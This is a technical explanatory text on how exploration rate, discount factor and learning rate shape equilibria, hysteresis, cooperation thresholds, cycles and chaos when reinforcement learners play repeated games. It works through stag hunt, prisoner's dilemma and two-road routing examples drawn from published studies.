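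For the first stag hunt, a potential is 1 when both hunt stag, 1.5 when both hunt hare and 0 otherwise. The 1 and 1.5 are what a hunter would lose by switching alone (3 − 2 and 1.5 − 0). The hare peak is therefore higher, even though hunting stag together gives each hunter twice the payoff. Entropy adds a term that is largest in the middle of the landscape, and as T grows, the lower stag peak disappears first.

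The equilibria of a two-player coordination game form a surface when plotted against both players' exploration rates. Leonardos and Piliouras proved that the surface's shape depends on how well the players' interests align. In the stag hunt, where each hunter prefers to hunt stag only if their partner does so with probability above one half, the surface has two separate pieces. Enough exploration by either hunter moves the pair permanently to the hare piece. If one hunter's exploration rate stays at T = 0.1, the other's must exceed about 0.96 to cause this move, compared with 0.363 when both explore equally.

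When the two players prefer different equilibria, the surface can be a single folded piece. Leonardos and Piliouras's example is the battle of the sexes, in which two players want to coordinate but disagree about where. In their simulations, one player kept the same exploration schedule across two runs, and the pair reached different equilibria depending on the other player's schedule.

Yang, Piliouras and Basanta (2017), in *Bifurcation Mechanism Design*, worked out how to steer such a pair. In their example, the players earn 10 and 2 if both choose A, 5 and 4 if both choose B, and nothing otherwise. They start near B, with temperatures of 1 and 2. Raising the first player's temperature above about 1.5 removes the equilibrium near B. After that temperature is lowered back to 1, the first player chooses A 99.7 per cent of the time, and total payoffs are higher than before. By their formula,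 the second player's temperature must stay above 1.44, or the same changes would lead the pair to B. Yang and colleagues also proved that changing temperatures cannot steer a stag hunt like the first one to its better equilibrium.

The gains and losses from exploration have no upper limit. To prove this, Leonardos and Piliouras constructed two families of games:

| This player's choice | Game 1: partner plays A | Game 1: partner plays B | Game 2: partner plays A | Game 2: partner plays B |
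|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2M | 0 | 2M | 1.5 |
| B | 2M − 1 | 2 | 2M − 1 | 2 |

In both games, the players earn 2M each if they coordinate on A and 2 each if they coordinate on B, where M can be any large number. A burst of exploration moves a pair from A to B in the first game, which divides each player's payoff by M, and from B to A in the second, which multiplies it by M.

Learning depends only on the difference between the two actions' payoffs, and M cancels out of it. In the first game, that difference is 3x − 2, where x is the partner's probability of playing A. The equilibrium at A therefore vanishes at a T of about 0.32, whether its payoff is 20 or 20 million. This can happen even when both agents learn well. Leonardos and Piliouras proved that each agent's total shortfall against the best fixed policy in hindsight, counting the entropy bonus, stays below a constant.

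These existence results show what exploration can do in suitably chosen games. To see what happens in larger games, Leonardos and Piliouras simulated two players with ten actions each and a randomly generated potential. They started runs near each of the 100 pairs of actions, raised exploration and then lowered it again. All the runs ended at the best outcome, which had a potential of 10. When one player explored less, all the runs, including those that had started near the best outcome, ended at an outcome with a potential of 9.56. In these simulations, temporarily raising exploration removed the effect of the starting point but did not guarantee the best outcome.

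### Which two-action games have a critical exploration rate

For symmetric games in which both players explore equally and play the same policy, Kianercy and Galstyan found a formula for the critical rates. It uses two numbers, which for the first stag hunt are a = 2.5/T and b = −1.5/T. Three equilibria exist when a is above 4 and b lies between

b₋ = ln[(a + r)/(a − r)] − (a + r)/2

b₊ = ln[(a − r)/(a + r)] − (a − r)/2

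where r = √(a² − 4a). At T = 0.363, a is 6.9 and b is −4.1, which is the value of b₋.

On a plot of a against b, these two boundaries are curves of saddle-node bifurcations that meet at a cusp bifurcation, where a = 4 and b = −2. Raising T moves a game in a straight line towards a = b = 0. Most lines that start between the curves cross one of them, which makes behaviour jump. Only the line b = −a/2 passes through the cusp, where behaviour changes continuously.

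The first stag hunt follows that line if we lower the payoff for a joint hare hunt from 1.5 to 1, so that neither equilibrium is risk-dominant. The probability of hunting stag at the stag equilibrium then falls from 0.76 at T = 0.45 to 0.62 at T = 0.49, and reaches 0.5 at T = 0.5 without a jump. But the balance has to be exact. With a payoff of 1.1, the probability still jumps from 0.71 to 0.13.

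In anti-coordination games, each player does best by choosing differently from the other. Kianercy and Galstyan's example is hawk–dove, in which one player is aggressive and the other gives way. This game also has a critical exploration rate, about 0.73 for their payoffs. But when the game is symmetric, the change is continuous, and the two players' roles gradually become more alike until they are the same.

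When both players explore equally, games with a single Nash equilibrium have no critical rate. In the prisoner's dilemma with Kianercy and Galstyan's payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, the probability of cooperating rises smoothly with exploration, from 0.02 at T = 0.5 to 0.13 at T = 1 and 0.30 at T = 2. In matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, learning settles at an even mix of heads and tails at any positive temperature.

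Unequal exploration creates an exception. Suppose the first player always prefers action A, by 0.1 if the second player chooses B and by 1.1 if the second chooses A. The second player, who hardly explores, prefers A only if the first chooses it more than 80 per cent of the time. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to choose A. Kianercy and Galstyan's formulas give two stable outcomes when the first player's temperature is between about 0.07 and 0.79, one in which the second player chooses A and one in which it chooses B. Below that range, only the A outcome remains, because the first player chooses A often enough for the second to choose it too. Above it, only the B outcome remains, because the first player is too random for the second to choose A. A second player that starts with A therefore jumps to B when the temperature rises above 0.79, and returns to A only when the temperature falls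 below 0.07.

### How far the result carries over

The equation describes learning without noise, but real agents learn from individual rewards, which vary. At T = 0.36, the stag equilibrium is at 0.85 and the ridge is at 0.80, so a few unlucky rewards in a row could push the hunters past the ridge before the equilibrium vanishes. With noise, the collapse should happen at somewhat different temperatures in different runs, mostly below 0.363.

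Another simplification is that the equation corrects the estimates for all actions equally often, whereas an ordinary Q-learner corrects only the estimate for the action it just took. The equilibria are the same in both cases, because each estimate still settles at its action's average reward, but the learner follows a different path because its estimates for rare actions adjust slowly. Leonardos and Piliouras's coordination-game simulations made 1,000 Q-value updates for each change of policy and used average rewards, so they illustrate the equation more than they test it on ordinary learners. The two researchers also found that, outside potential games, the outcome depended critically on how they divided time into steps.

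*Learning Dynamics of the Influencer's Game in Resource Landscapes* (2026) provides some evidence that bifurcations survive in step-by-step learning. Its agents choose positions along a line and compete for the resources there. In theory, when each agent's competitive reach shrinks past a threshold, a shared position becomes unstable and the agents split into clusters. Groups of three and six Q-learners with separate tables did split near the predicted threshold, but their thresholds differed systematically from those of smooth learning. Some groups of three kept oscillating instead of settling. Because the paper varied competitive reach, which is a feature of the game, it supports the general method but doesn't test the effect of exploration.

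Softmax thresholds also depend on how the designer lists the actions. *Equilibrium notions and framing effects* points out that adding identical options can change a quantal response equilibrium. If each hunter has two identical options for hunting hare instead of one, the critical temperature in the first stag hunt falls from 0.363 to 0.261. At T = 0.3, hunters could therefore keep hunting stag with one hare option but not with two.

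With epsilon-greedy choice, by contrast, the policy depends only on which estimate is highest. As *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* explains, this divides the possible Q-values into a finite number of regions, each with one fixed policy. In the stag hunt, a hunter who rates stag higher hunts it with probability 1 − ε/2, if random choices are drawn from both actions. The partner prefers stag as long as this probability is above 0.6, so the stag equilibrium exists only while ε is below 0.8.

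Stag hunting survives under epsilon-greedy choice when hunters randomly choose hare up to 40 per cent of the time, but it collapses at 18 per cent under softmax. Softmax hunters explore more as the advantage of stag shrinks, which shrinks it further, while ε stays fixed. Both rules still produce hysteresis. Under epsilon-greedy choice, for example, hunters who have switched to hare do not switch back when ε falls. Epsilon-greedy learning may also never settle. Kianercy and Galstyan contrast their prisoner's dilemma result with earlier work in which epsilon-greedy learners kept alternating between strategies from some starting points.

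Memory and a changing environment can reverse the effect of exploration. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* studies a prisoner's dilemma in which any defection ruins the environment. Neither agent then earns anything until the environment recovers, which has a 5 per cent chance of happening each round. At a discount factor of 0.9 and an exploration strength of 0.5, about half of the starting policies lead to cooperation. When exploration strength is 1.5, the defecting equilibrium has merged with an unstable one and vanished, and every starting policy that gives both actions some probability leads to cooperation. Even stronger exploration undermines cooperation, because it also weakens the agents' preference for cooperating.

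For epsilon-greedy learners with one round of memory, the boundary that Meylahn and Schäfer derived from Q-value gaps also depends on the exploration rate, ε. Random events can reverse a small gap more easily than a large one, so the boundary lies where the smallest gap when both agents play win-stay, lose-shift equals the smallest gap when both always defect. With payoffs of 1, 0.8, 0.1 and 0 and a discount factor of 0.65, defection should become the more common outcome when ε exceeds about 0.17.

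Meylahn and Schäfer's simulations also show how long hysteresis can last in agents that never stop exploring. If the learning rate is low enough, such agents keep returning to the same set of strategies, so the starting point should eventually stop mattering. They ran pairs of agents from ten different starting points for 200 million rounds. When the learning rate and ε were both at least 0.1, the share of time spent on each strategy was usually almost the same from every starting point. When both were much lower, it still depended on the starting point.

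## Discount factor: when the future counts enough to cooperate

Exploration can destroy a cooperative equilibrium that the payoffs would otherwise support. The discount factor γ helps determine whether such an equilibrium exists and whether learners find it. Cooperation becomes an equilibrium when γ reaches the equilibrium threshold, but agents that learn by trial and error may keep defecting until γ is much higher. The value at which they begin to cooperate, the learning threshold, depends on their starting point, learning rate and exploration as well as on the payoffs.

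### The equilibrium threshold

Suppose two players use grim trigger in the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. If both keep cooperating, each gets 3 in every round, which is worth 3/(1 − γ). A player who defects gets 5 at once, but the partner then defects for good, so the defector can get at most 1 in each later round. That is worth 5 + γ/(1 − γ). Cooperating is at least as good if

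3/(1 − γ) ≥ 5 + γ/(1 − γ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − γ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4γ, so γ must be at least 0.5. In general, the condition is γ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

This formula does not include S, the payoff for cooperating alone, because neither player receives it while both use grim trigger. But learners receive S whenever they cooperate with a partner that is still defecting. Risk dominance, a stricter condition that includes S, requires grim trigger to earn more than constant defection against a partner who picks between the two at random. This holds when γ exceeds (T + P − R − S)/(T − S), which is 0.6 with these payoffs.

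### Cooperation in an environment that can collapse

Barfuss and colleagues' model, in which averages changed smoothly but quartiles changed abruptly, illustrates the gap between the two thresholds well because both can be calculated. *Supplementary Information for Collective Cooperative Intelligence* (Barfuss, 2024) gives the details. Two agents share an environment that is either prosperous or degraded. While it is prosperous, they get 1 each if both cooperate and nothing if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator loses 2.

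Each defector also adds 10 percentage points to the chance that the environment collapses in that round. After a collapse, both agents lose 5 per round whatever they do, until the environment recovers. It has a 1 per cent chance of recovering each round, so recovery takes 100 rounds on average. The agents observe the state of the environment but not each other's past moves, so they cannot punish a defector, and their only long-term reason to cooperate is to avoid a collapse.

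Let D be the total advantage of being in a prosperous environment instead of a degraded one. If both agents always cooperate, the reward per round is 6 higher in a prosperous environment (1 instead of −5). This advantage lasts into the next round unless a degraded environment would have recovered by then, so D = 6 + 0.99γD, or 6/(1 − 0.99γ). A single defection raises the expected reward for that round from 1 to 2.2, even counting the risk of collapse, but it creates a 10 per cent chance of losing γD. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium if 0.1γD is at least 1.2, which is true when γ is at least 0.67.

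The same calculation for two defectors shows that mutual defection remains an equilibrium until γ reaches 0.91. Between 0.67 and 0.91, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both stable, and the agents' starting point determines which one they reach. When both agents start with the same probability of cooperating, they learn to cooperate only if that probability exceeds 0.85 at γ = 0.7, 0.40 at γ = 0.8, and 0.04 at γ = 0.9.

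Barfuss ran the model from 250 random starting policies at each of 31 discount factors, spaced as closely as 0.0125 in the range where behaviour changes. The agents used actor-critic learning, in which an agent estimates how good each situation is and adjusts its action probabilities directly. As with smooth Q-learning, the model used equations for the average update instead of the noisy updates of real agents.

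The typical run switched abruptly from full defection to full cooperation as γ rose. Barfuss and colleagues report that both outcomes occur when γ is between 0.7 and 0.85. The payoffs imply a somewhat wider range, from 0.67 to 0.91. Near either end of the wider range, one outcome has such a small basin of attraction that few or none of 250 random starts would fall in it.

Learners with noisy updates may cooperate at lower values of γ. Barfuss and colleagues cite a comparison of such equations with ordinary simulations, in which the randomness of learning made cooperation much more likely.

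### Slow learning near the boundary

At a γ of about 0.75, the agents took roughly twice as long to settle as at low values and about ten times as long as at high values. Researchers call this critical slowing down. Agents that start near the boundary between two basins of attraction learn slowly because neither action earns much more than the other. Part of the tenfold difference, however, arose because Barfuss did not rescale the rewards in this experiment, so a higher γ produced larger value estimates and therefore larger updates.

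Another experiment held γ at 0.75 and varied one agent's initial probability of cooperating in the prosperous environment across 300 runs. The other agent's probability started at 0.95. Every run ended in full cooperation or full defection. The pair learned to defect when the first agent started at 0.1647584 and to cooperate when it started at 0.1647587.

The runs closest to this boundary took about ten times as long to settle as those in which the second agent started close to full cooperation. Two of them seemed to converge after about 180 steps, stayed where they were for more than 200 steps, and then reached opposite outcomes. An experimenter who stopped at step 300 would have recorded the same partial cooperation in both.

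Barfuss and colleagues suggest that a slowdown in learning could serve as an early warning that a transition is near. Learners also slow down for other reasons, such as a low learning rate, so using this warning would require comparing runs at nearby settings.

### Raising and lowering γ during training

In the experiments so far, γ stayed fixed during each run. To test for hysteresis, Barfuss raised γ from 0.6 to almost 0.9 in steps of 0.005 and then lowered it again. The agents learned for up to 2,500 steps at each value and carried their policies over to the next. They defected until γ reached about 0.83, when they suddenly switched to full cooperation. On the way down, they kept cooperating until γ fell to about 0.71. Changing γ can therefore move the agents in both directions, whereas no change in temperature could bring back stag hunting in the stag hunt.

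Barfuss switched to SARSA for this run because actor-critic agents become so certain of one action that their learning practically stops. Each actor-critic update multiplies the current probability of an action, so a probability near zero stays near zero. SARSA is a relative of Q-learning that updates its estimates using the action the agent takes next instead of the best one available. The SARSA agents never stopped exploring. Barfuss set their choice intensity, 1/T, to 60 by trial and error.

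The choice intensity determines where the jumps occur and how wide the hysteresis is. Solving the softmax equilibrium condition for this game at a choice intensity of 60 shows that the defecting equilibrium vanishes when γ rises to about 0.83 and the cooperative one vanishes when γ falls to about 0.71, which matches the run. At a choice intensity of 20, the jumps would come at about 0.78 and 0.76, and a search that varies γ in steps of 0.05 could easily miss the gap between them.

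### A fitted frontier for Q-learners

Q-learners that remember one round are harder to analyse, because each agent has eight estimates that change together. Schaefer looked for a formula to predict their learning threshold from the payoffs and the hyperparameters. He started from the landscape in which grim trigger and constant defection are the two valleys.

The position of the ridge between them does not show how strongly each valley attracts learners. As a measure of that pull, Schaefer used the depth of each valley below the ridge, which corresponds to the kinetic energy a ball would gain by rolling to the bottom. He then divided the depth of the cooperative valley by that of the defecting one. If the ridge is at p, his formulas simplify to

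energy ratio = (1 − p)³(1 + p) / [p³(2 − p)]

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the ratio grows very quickly as γ rises:

| Discount factor γ | Position of the ridge p | Energy ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.27 | 14 |
| 0.9 | 0.06 | 2,200 |

A ratio of 1 means that both valleys are equally deep, which happens exactly where grim trigger becomes risk-dominant. For Q-learners this is often not enough. In Schaefer's simulations, cooperative strategies began to appear when

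energy ratio = K(α) × ε × γ/(1 − γ)

He estimated K(α) separately for each learning rate, getting about 31 at a learning rate of 0.01, 330 at 0.05 and 1,400 at 0.1. Learners that explore more or learn faster therefore need a deeper cooperative valley. Between γ = 0.6 and γ = 0.9, the last factor grows only from 1.5 to 9, while the energy ratio grows about 2,200-fold.

Solving the formula for γ with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 gives these learning thresholds:

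| | Exploration rate 0.01 | Exploration rate 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Learning rate 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.88 |

The equilibrium threshold is 0.5 in all four cases. According to the formula, a γ of 0.7 is above the learning threshold for both slow learners, or very close to it for the one that explores often, and below the threshold for both fast learners. So changing the learning rate can switch cooperation on or off without changing what the agents are trying to achieve.

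Schaefer fitted this frontier to simulations but did not prove it. He tested 150,000 combinations of payoffs, discount factors, learning rates and exploration rates, playing 100 games of a million rounds for each. The learning and exploration rates were all between 0.01 and 0.1. The frontier still held when selected games lasted five million rounds and when the agents started with pessimistic estimates, although the pessimistic agents cooperated less.

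Its predictions are approximate. Judging by the average squared errors he reports, the energy ratio at which cooperation rose fastest typically differed from the prediction by a factor of three to four. In the table above, an error of that size would move the 0.75 threshold to about 0.68 or 0.82.

Cooperation rose abruptly in some games and gradually in others. To compare games, Schaefer rescaled the payoffs so that mutual defection pays 0 and defecting against a cooperator pays 1. Mutual cooperation then pays r, and grim trigger is an equilibrium if r + γ − 1 is at least zero. The share of cooperative strategies jumped at the frontier when r + γ − 1 was greater than about 0.5, half its maximum, and rose gradually when it was smaller. When it was close to zero, some slow learners cooperated at high rates even before they reached the frontier.

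Payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 give an r of 0.5, so the margin is γ − 0.5 and never reaches the sharp zone. In this game, the frontier should mark the start of a gradual rise. This prediction is an extrapolation, because the lowest r in the simulations was 0.525 and Schaefer estimated K(α) only from games in the sharp zone.

The results also depend on his definition of cooperation, which counts a pair of strategies as cooperative if the agents recover from mutual defection and neither is exploited more than half the time. This excludes grim trigger, which never recovers, even though the landscape behind the formula assumes that strategy. Most of the cooperative pairs consisted of two agents that always cooperate, two that play win-stay, lose-shift, or two that alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Win-stay, lose-shift is not an equilibrium with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, which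 is another reason to treat the thresholds in the table as rough.

### Q-learners at four discount factors

In *Algorithmic Cooperation*, Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026) compared Q-learners with people in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They set the payoffs at 50 for defecting against a cooperator, 25 for mutual defection and 12 for cooperating alone. The payoff for mutual cooperation was 32, 40 or 48. They trained 1,000 pairs of learners for each mutual-cooperation payoff at discount factors of 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 and 0.95.

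In the main experiments, the agents remembered one round and had a learning rate of 0.15. Exploration faded slowly enough that, on average, an agent would try each entry in its table about 20 times through random exploration alone. Training stopped when neither agent's policy had changed for 100 million rounds, or after a billion rounds in total. Cooperation was then measured over 1,000 rounds without further learning.

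An earlier version of the study, *Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2024), gives the values of γ above which grim trigger is an equilibrium and above which it is risk-dominant. The table lists these values next to the cooperation rates from the 2026 version.

| Reward for mutual cooperation | Equilibrium from | Risk-dominant from | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.75 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.95 |
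|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0% | 0% | 9% | 38% |
| 40 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0% | 0.35% | 39% | 55% |
| 48 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 3% | 31% | 66% | 60% |

With a reward of 40, cooperation is both an equilibrium and risk-dominant at γ = 0.75, yet the learners almost never cooperated. People cooperated about 60 per cent of the time under the same conditions, so the game does not rule out cooperation. For these payoffs, Schaefer's formula gives a learning threshold of about γ = 0.83 at a learning rate of 0.1 and an exploration rate of 0.01. That fits the rise in cooperation between γ = 0.75 and 0.9, but the comparison is loose because the agents here learned faster and explored less over time.

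Kasberger and colleagues conclude that learners cooperate only where grim trigger is an equilibrium, but don't always cooperate there. The table supports the second claim better than the first. Several combinations above the equilibrium threshold produced no cooperation, but only one of the twelve, a reward of 32 with a γ of 0.5, lies below the threshold, and it produced no cooperation either.

Four discount factors are too few to show whether the rise is sharp, but individual pairs differed greatly. With a reward of 40 and a γ of 0.9, the standard deviation across pairs was 45 percentage points. It would have been 49 if every pair had either always or never cooperated, so most pairs must have been close to one extreme.

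Longer exploration made the rise steeper at a reward of 40. When agents could expect 1,000 random tries per entry instead of 20, cooperation went from zero at γ = 0.75 to 20 per cent at 0.9 and 85 per cent at 0.95. At a reward of 32, more exploration reduced cooperation at γ = 0.95 from 38 to 8 per cent.

Win-stay, lose-shift may explain the difference. It became the most common strategy in the more cooperative games when agents explored a lot. With a reward of 40, it is an equilibrium at any γ above 0.67. With a reward of 32, it is not an equilibrium at any γ, because a defector collects 50 + 25γ over two rounds, compared with 32 + 32γ for continuing to cooperate. Kasberger and colleagues describe it as an equilibrium at a reward of 32 and a γ of 0.95, which contradicts this calculation.

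A higher γ did not always bring more cooperation. With a reward of 48 and little exploration, the cooperation rate fell from 66 to 60 per cent as γ rose from 0.9 to 0.95. Many agents had learned to cooperate only after a round in which both had defected, a strategy that Kasberger and colleagues call win-shift, lose-shift. Two such agents alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, so they cooperate half the time. The strategy's share grew from 56 to 64 per cent, which brought the average cooperation rate closer to one half.

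This strategy can arise by accident. Two agents that keep defecting may lower their estimates of defection's value until both try cooperation at about the same time. The reward of 48 then reinforces the switch to cooperation, but only when both have just defected. If exploration fades before the agents learn the alternatives, they keep alternating. The decline in cooperation disappeared with 1,000 random tries per entry.

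The learning threshold also depends on how agents are paired. In another experiment, Kasberger and colleagues put ten learners in a group and gave each a new partner after every game, with γ setting the average length of a game. Cooperation stayed below 10 per cent except when γ was 0.95 and the reward was 40 or 48. Win-shift, lose-shift disappeared, and most of the remaining cooperation relied on grim trigger. Changing partners does not change the equilibrium threshold for grim trigger within each game, but it raises the γ at which agents learn to cooperate.

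## Learning rate: from settling down to cycles and chaos

According to Schaefer's formula, Q-learners that learn faster need a higher discount factor before they cooperate. The smooth Q-learning equation cannot show this effect because it treats learning as a continuous flow, while real learners move in steps. A large step can carry them past the point they were heading for and lets chance rewards move their estimates further. Either of these can change where learning ends up.

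A ball that moves downhill in steps can overshoot the bottom of a valley. Suppose the slope at distance d from the bottom is kd, and each step is the slope times a learning rate η. After one step, the remaining distance is (1 − ηk)d. If ηk is below 1, the ball approaches the bottom from one side. If ηk is between 1 and 2, the ball overshoots but lands closer each time, and if ηk is above 2, it lands further away than it started. For a single learner, the steepness k is usually a property of the task, but when many agents learn together, their reactions to each other add to it.

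### Two roads

Suppose many drivers travel every day between two towns by one of two roads, each of which costs more the more traffic it carries. Let N be the total traffic, x the share of drivers on the first road, and b the share at which both roads cost the same. A trip costs (1 − b)Nx on the first road and bN(1 − x) on the second, so the first road costs N(x − b) more. At x = b, no driver gains by switching, and the drivers' total cost is as low as it can be.

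The drivers learn by multiplicative weights, a standard learning rule. After each day they multiply the probability of taking each road by (1 − η) raised to the power of that road's cost, and then rescale the two probabilities so that they add up to 1. Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019), in *The route to chaos in routing games*, write the next day's share as

x′ = x / (x + (1 − x) exp(a(x − b)))

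where a = N ln(1/(1 − η)), which is close to Nη when η is small. Doubling the traffic therefore has about the same effect as doubling the learning rate.

The rule is simpler in log-odds: ln(x/(1 − x)) falls by a(x − b) each day. Near b, a small change in the log-odds changes x by b(1 − b) times as much. A small deviation d from b therefore becomes

[1 − a·b(1 − b)] d

one day later. It shrinks only if the bracket lies between −1 and 1, so the equilibrium is stable only while a·b(1 − b) is below 2. If the two roads are identical, b is 0.5 and the limit is a = 8. With 1,000 units of traffic, the drivers reach this limit at a learning rate just under 0.008.

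The table shows what happens if 51 per cent of drivers start on the first of two identical roads.

| a | Deviation multiplied by | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 10 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | −0.75 | 49.3% | 50.6% | 49.6% | 50.1% | 50% |
| 8 | −1 | 49.0% | 51.0% | 49.0% | 51.0% | 50%, very slowly |
| 9 | −1.25 | 48.8% | 51.6% | 48.1% | 58.9% | Alternates between 22% and 78% |

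At a = 8, the deviation shrinks but takes about 5,600 days to halve. At a = 9, it grows until the drivers swing between the roads every day, and their average cost is 30 per cent above the minimum. As a grows further, nearly all of them take the same road on any given day, which doubles the cost.

The group overshoots because all the drivers react to the same costs at once. If the other drivers kept to fixed habits, the costs would barely change, and a single learner could move steadily towards the lower-cost road at any learning rate.

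The change at a = 8 is continuous but steep. Just above this limit, the swing grows with the square root of a − 8, so at a = 8.1 the share already alternates between 40 and 60 per cent. There is no hysteresis, so lowering a below 8 again returns the drivers to an even split.

### When cycles give way to chaos

Chotibut and colleagues proved that identical roads never produce anything more complicated than this two-day cycle. If the roads differ, so that b is not 0.5, chaos always appears when a is large enough, but their theorem gives no formula for how large a must be.

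With b = 0.7, the equilibrium becomes unstable at a = 9.5. At a = 11, the share on the first road alternates between 50 and 90 per cent. This two-day cycle becomes unstable at a calculated value of about a = 12.9, after which the pattern takes four days to repeat. This is called period doubling, and further doublings to eight days, sixteen days and so on follow at ever shorter intervals in a. In Chotibut and colleagues' simulations, the intervals shrank by a factor approaching 4.67, a constant known from many other systems. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into a finite range of a, with chaos beyond it.

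Chaos here means Li-Yorke chaos, named after the mathematicians Tien-Yien Li and James Yorke. The map has cycles of every length, and it has an uncountable set of starting points whose paths repeatedly come arbitrarily close together and then separate again. Li and Yorke proved that a cycle of length three guarantees both properties. With b = 0.7 such a cycle exists at a = 18, so raising the learning rate by a factor of less than two takes the drivers from a stable equilibrium to chaos.

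A system that is chaotic in this sense can still produce runs that look regular. As a increases, stable cycles of various lengths appear and vanish, and most starting points may settle into one of them even though chaotic paths also exist. Two stable cycles can also coexist, as Chotibut and colleagues found at b = 0.61, where the starting point determined which cycle the drivers reached and their travel cost.

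Chotibut and colleagues proved that the long-run average share on the first road is exactly b for every a, whether the drivers settle, alternate or behave chaotically. An experimenter who recorded only that average would therefore miss the instability. It appears only in the daily variation and in the cost, which rises in proportion to the variance.

An earlier proof, in *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games* (Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras, 2017), concerned just two drivers. It gave both drivers the same starting probabilities, which reduces their game to the map above. One of its two examples corresponds to a = 10 and b = 0.5, where each driver's probability of taking the first road alternates between 14 and 86 per cent. The other corresponds to a = 24 and b = 0.75 and is chaotic. With costs between 0 and 1, however, these examples need learning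 rates of 0.99995 and above, whereas heavy traffic makes instability possible at ordinary learning rates.

Palaiopanos and colleagues also proved that a small change in the learning rule removes the problem. If agents multiply each probability by 1 − η × cost instead of (1 − η)^cost, they converge in every congestion game, with any number of agents. The agents can have different learning rates, as long as the multiplier stays positive. The two rules are nearly identical when η is small. In the example with identical roads, drivers using the altered rule get almost exactly to the equilibrium in one day, at the same learning rate that makes them alternate forever under the original rule.

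Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2025) proved in *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* that when the roads differ, fast enough learning still leads to chaos even if drivers have different learning rates and starting probabilities. One might expect these differences to keep the drivers from all overshooting together.

The stability condition also extends to such a population. Each driver contributes a·x(1 − x), where a is that driver's own value and x is the probability that the driver takes the first road, and the average contribution must stay below 2. Suppose half the drivers have an a of 4, the other half have an a of 14, and all choose each road half the time. The average contribution is then 2.25, so the group is unstable even though half its drivers learn slowly. Drivers who almost always take the same road contribute very little, however fast they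 learn.

### Learners that forget

Under multiplicative weights, drivers never forget, because their log-odds add up all past cost differences with equal weight. A Q-learner does forget: each update shrinks the old estimate by a factor of 1 − α before adding the new reward. Suppose drivers on two identical roads are Q-learners that use softmax choice and see both roads' costs each day. Near an even split, one day of learning multiplies a small deviation by

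1 − α − αN/(4T)

With 100 units of traffic and a temperature of 1, the multiplier is 1 − 26α. At a learning rate of 0.07, it is −0.82 and the drivers settle at an even split. At 0.08, it is −1.08 and the share of drivers on each route ends up alternating between 33 and 67 per cent. The costs, temperature and equilibrium are the same in both cases, and the smooth equation predicts an even split at every learning rate.

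*Unpredictable dynamics in congestion games* adds memory loss to the two-road game and proves that it can prevent chaos when the roads differ. When drivers react very strongly to costs, increasing memory loss widens the range of b for which almost every starting point leads to a two-day cycle. With complete memory loss, this happens for every b, because tomorrow's share depends only on today's costs, so more drivers on a road today always means fewer tomorrow. Under such a rule, the share can settle or alternate between two values, but it cannot follow a longer cycle.

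### Games with many moves

*Unpredictable dynamics in congestion games* (2022) takes its model of memory loss from Galla and Farmer's *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games* (2011). Galla and Farmer asked how often learning fails to settle in games not designed to be difficult. They generated two-player games with random payoffs and 50 possible moves per player. The payoff correlation controlled how far the players' interests conflicted. At −1, one player's gain is always the other's loss, and at 0 their payoffs are unrelated.

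The players updated a score for every move after each step. Memory loss, between 0 and 1, was the fraction of the old score they dropped. The intensity of choice controlled how strongly they favoured moves with high scores. Galla and Farmer kept this intensity at 0.01, so the players changed their behaviour slowly. Each point on the map is an average over at least ten random games.

| | Short memory | Long memory |
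|---|---|---|
| Payoffs close to fully opposed | Fixed points | Depends on how long the memory is |
| Payoffs unrelated | Depends on how short the memory is | Cycles or chaos |

Chaos was most complex when payoffs were moderately opposed, at a correlation of about −0.6, and memory was very long. Galla and Farmer could not explain why. In the most complex cases, a player would use a move often for a short time and then almost never, with probabilities as low as 10⁻⁷². Some runs followed a complicated path for a long time and then suddenly settled at a fixed point, so they could be misclassified if stopped too early.

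The players in this chaos kept moving because each one's best reply changed as the other adapted. They took small steps, so overshooting does not explain it. In the limit of small steps, their learning follows the smooth Q-learning equation, with a temperature equal to memory loss divided by intensity of choice. For a Q-learner with softmax choice, memory loss is α and the intensity is α/T, so the ratio is T at any learning rate. For slow Q-learners, the boundary on Galla and Farmer's map is therefore a critical temperature, and the learning rate matters only once the steps are large.

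Galla and Farmer used methods from statistical physics to calculate the boundary for games with infinitely many moves, and it matched their simulations well. They found the cycles and chaos in the simulations. *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (2016) reproduces the two-player results and finds that complex behaviour becomes more likely as players are added. When payoffs are positively correlated, long memory leads instead to many fixed points, so the outcome depends on where learning starts. *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017) reports that small games can be chaotic too, but their chaos has few dimensions, so an observant opponent may be able to predict some of it.

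### The learning rate as a source of noise

So far the learners have reacted to average rewards. When they learn from individual rewards, the learning rate also determines how much their estimates fluctuate. If rewards vary with a standard deviation of 1, an estimate with a constant learning rate α keeps varying with a standard deviation of √(α/(2 − α)), which is 0.07 at a learning rate of 0.01 and 0.23 at 0.1.

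This modest difference can greatly change how often rare events happen. Suppose an action is worth 0.5 more than its alternative, whose value the agent knows exactly, and rewards follow a normal distribution. The agent ranks the two actions wrongly about 1 time in 70 at a learning rate of 0.1, but only about 1 time in a trillion at 0.01. If a wrong ranking can push a pair of learners into another basin of attraction, a pair using the higher rate will soon leave its basin, while a pair using the lower rate will stay for longer than any experiment could run.

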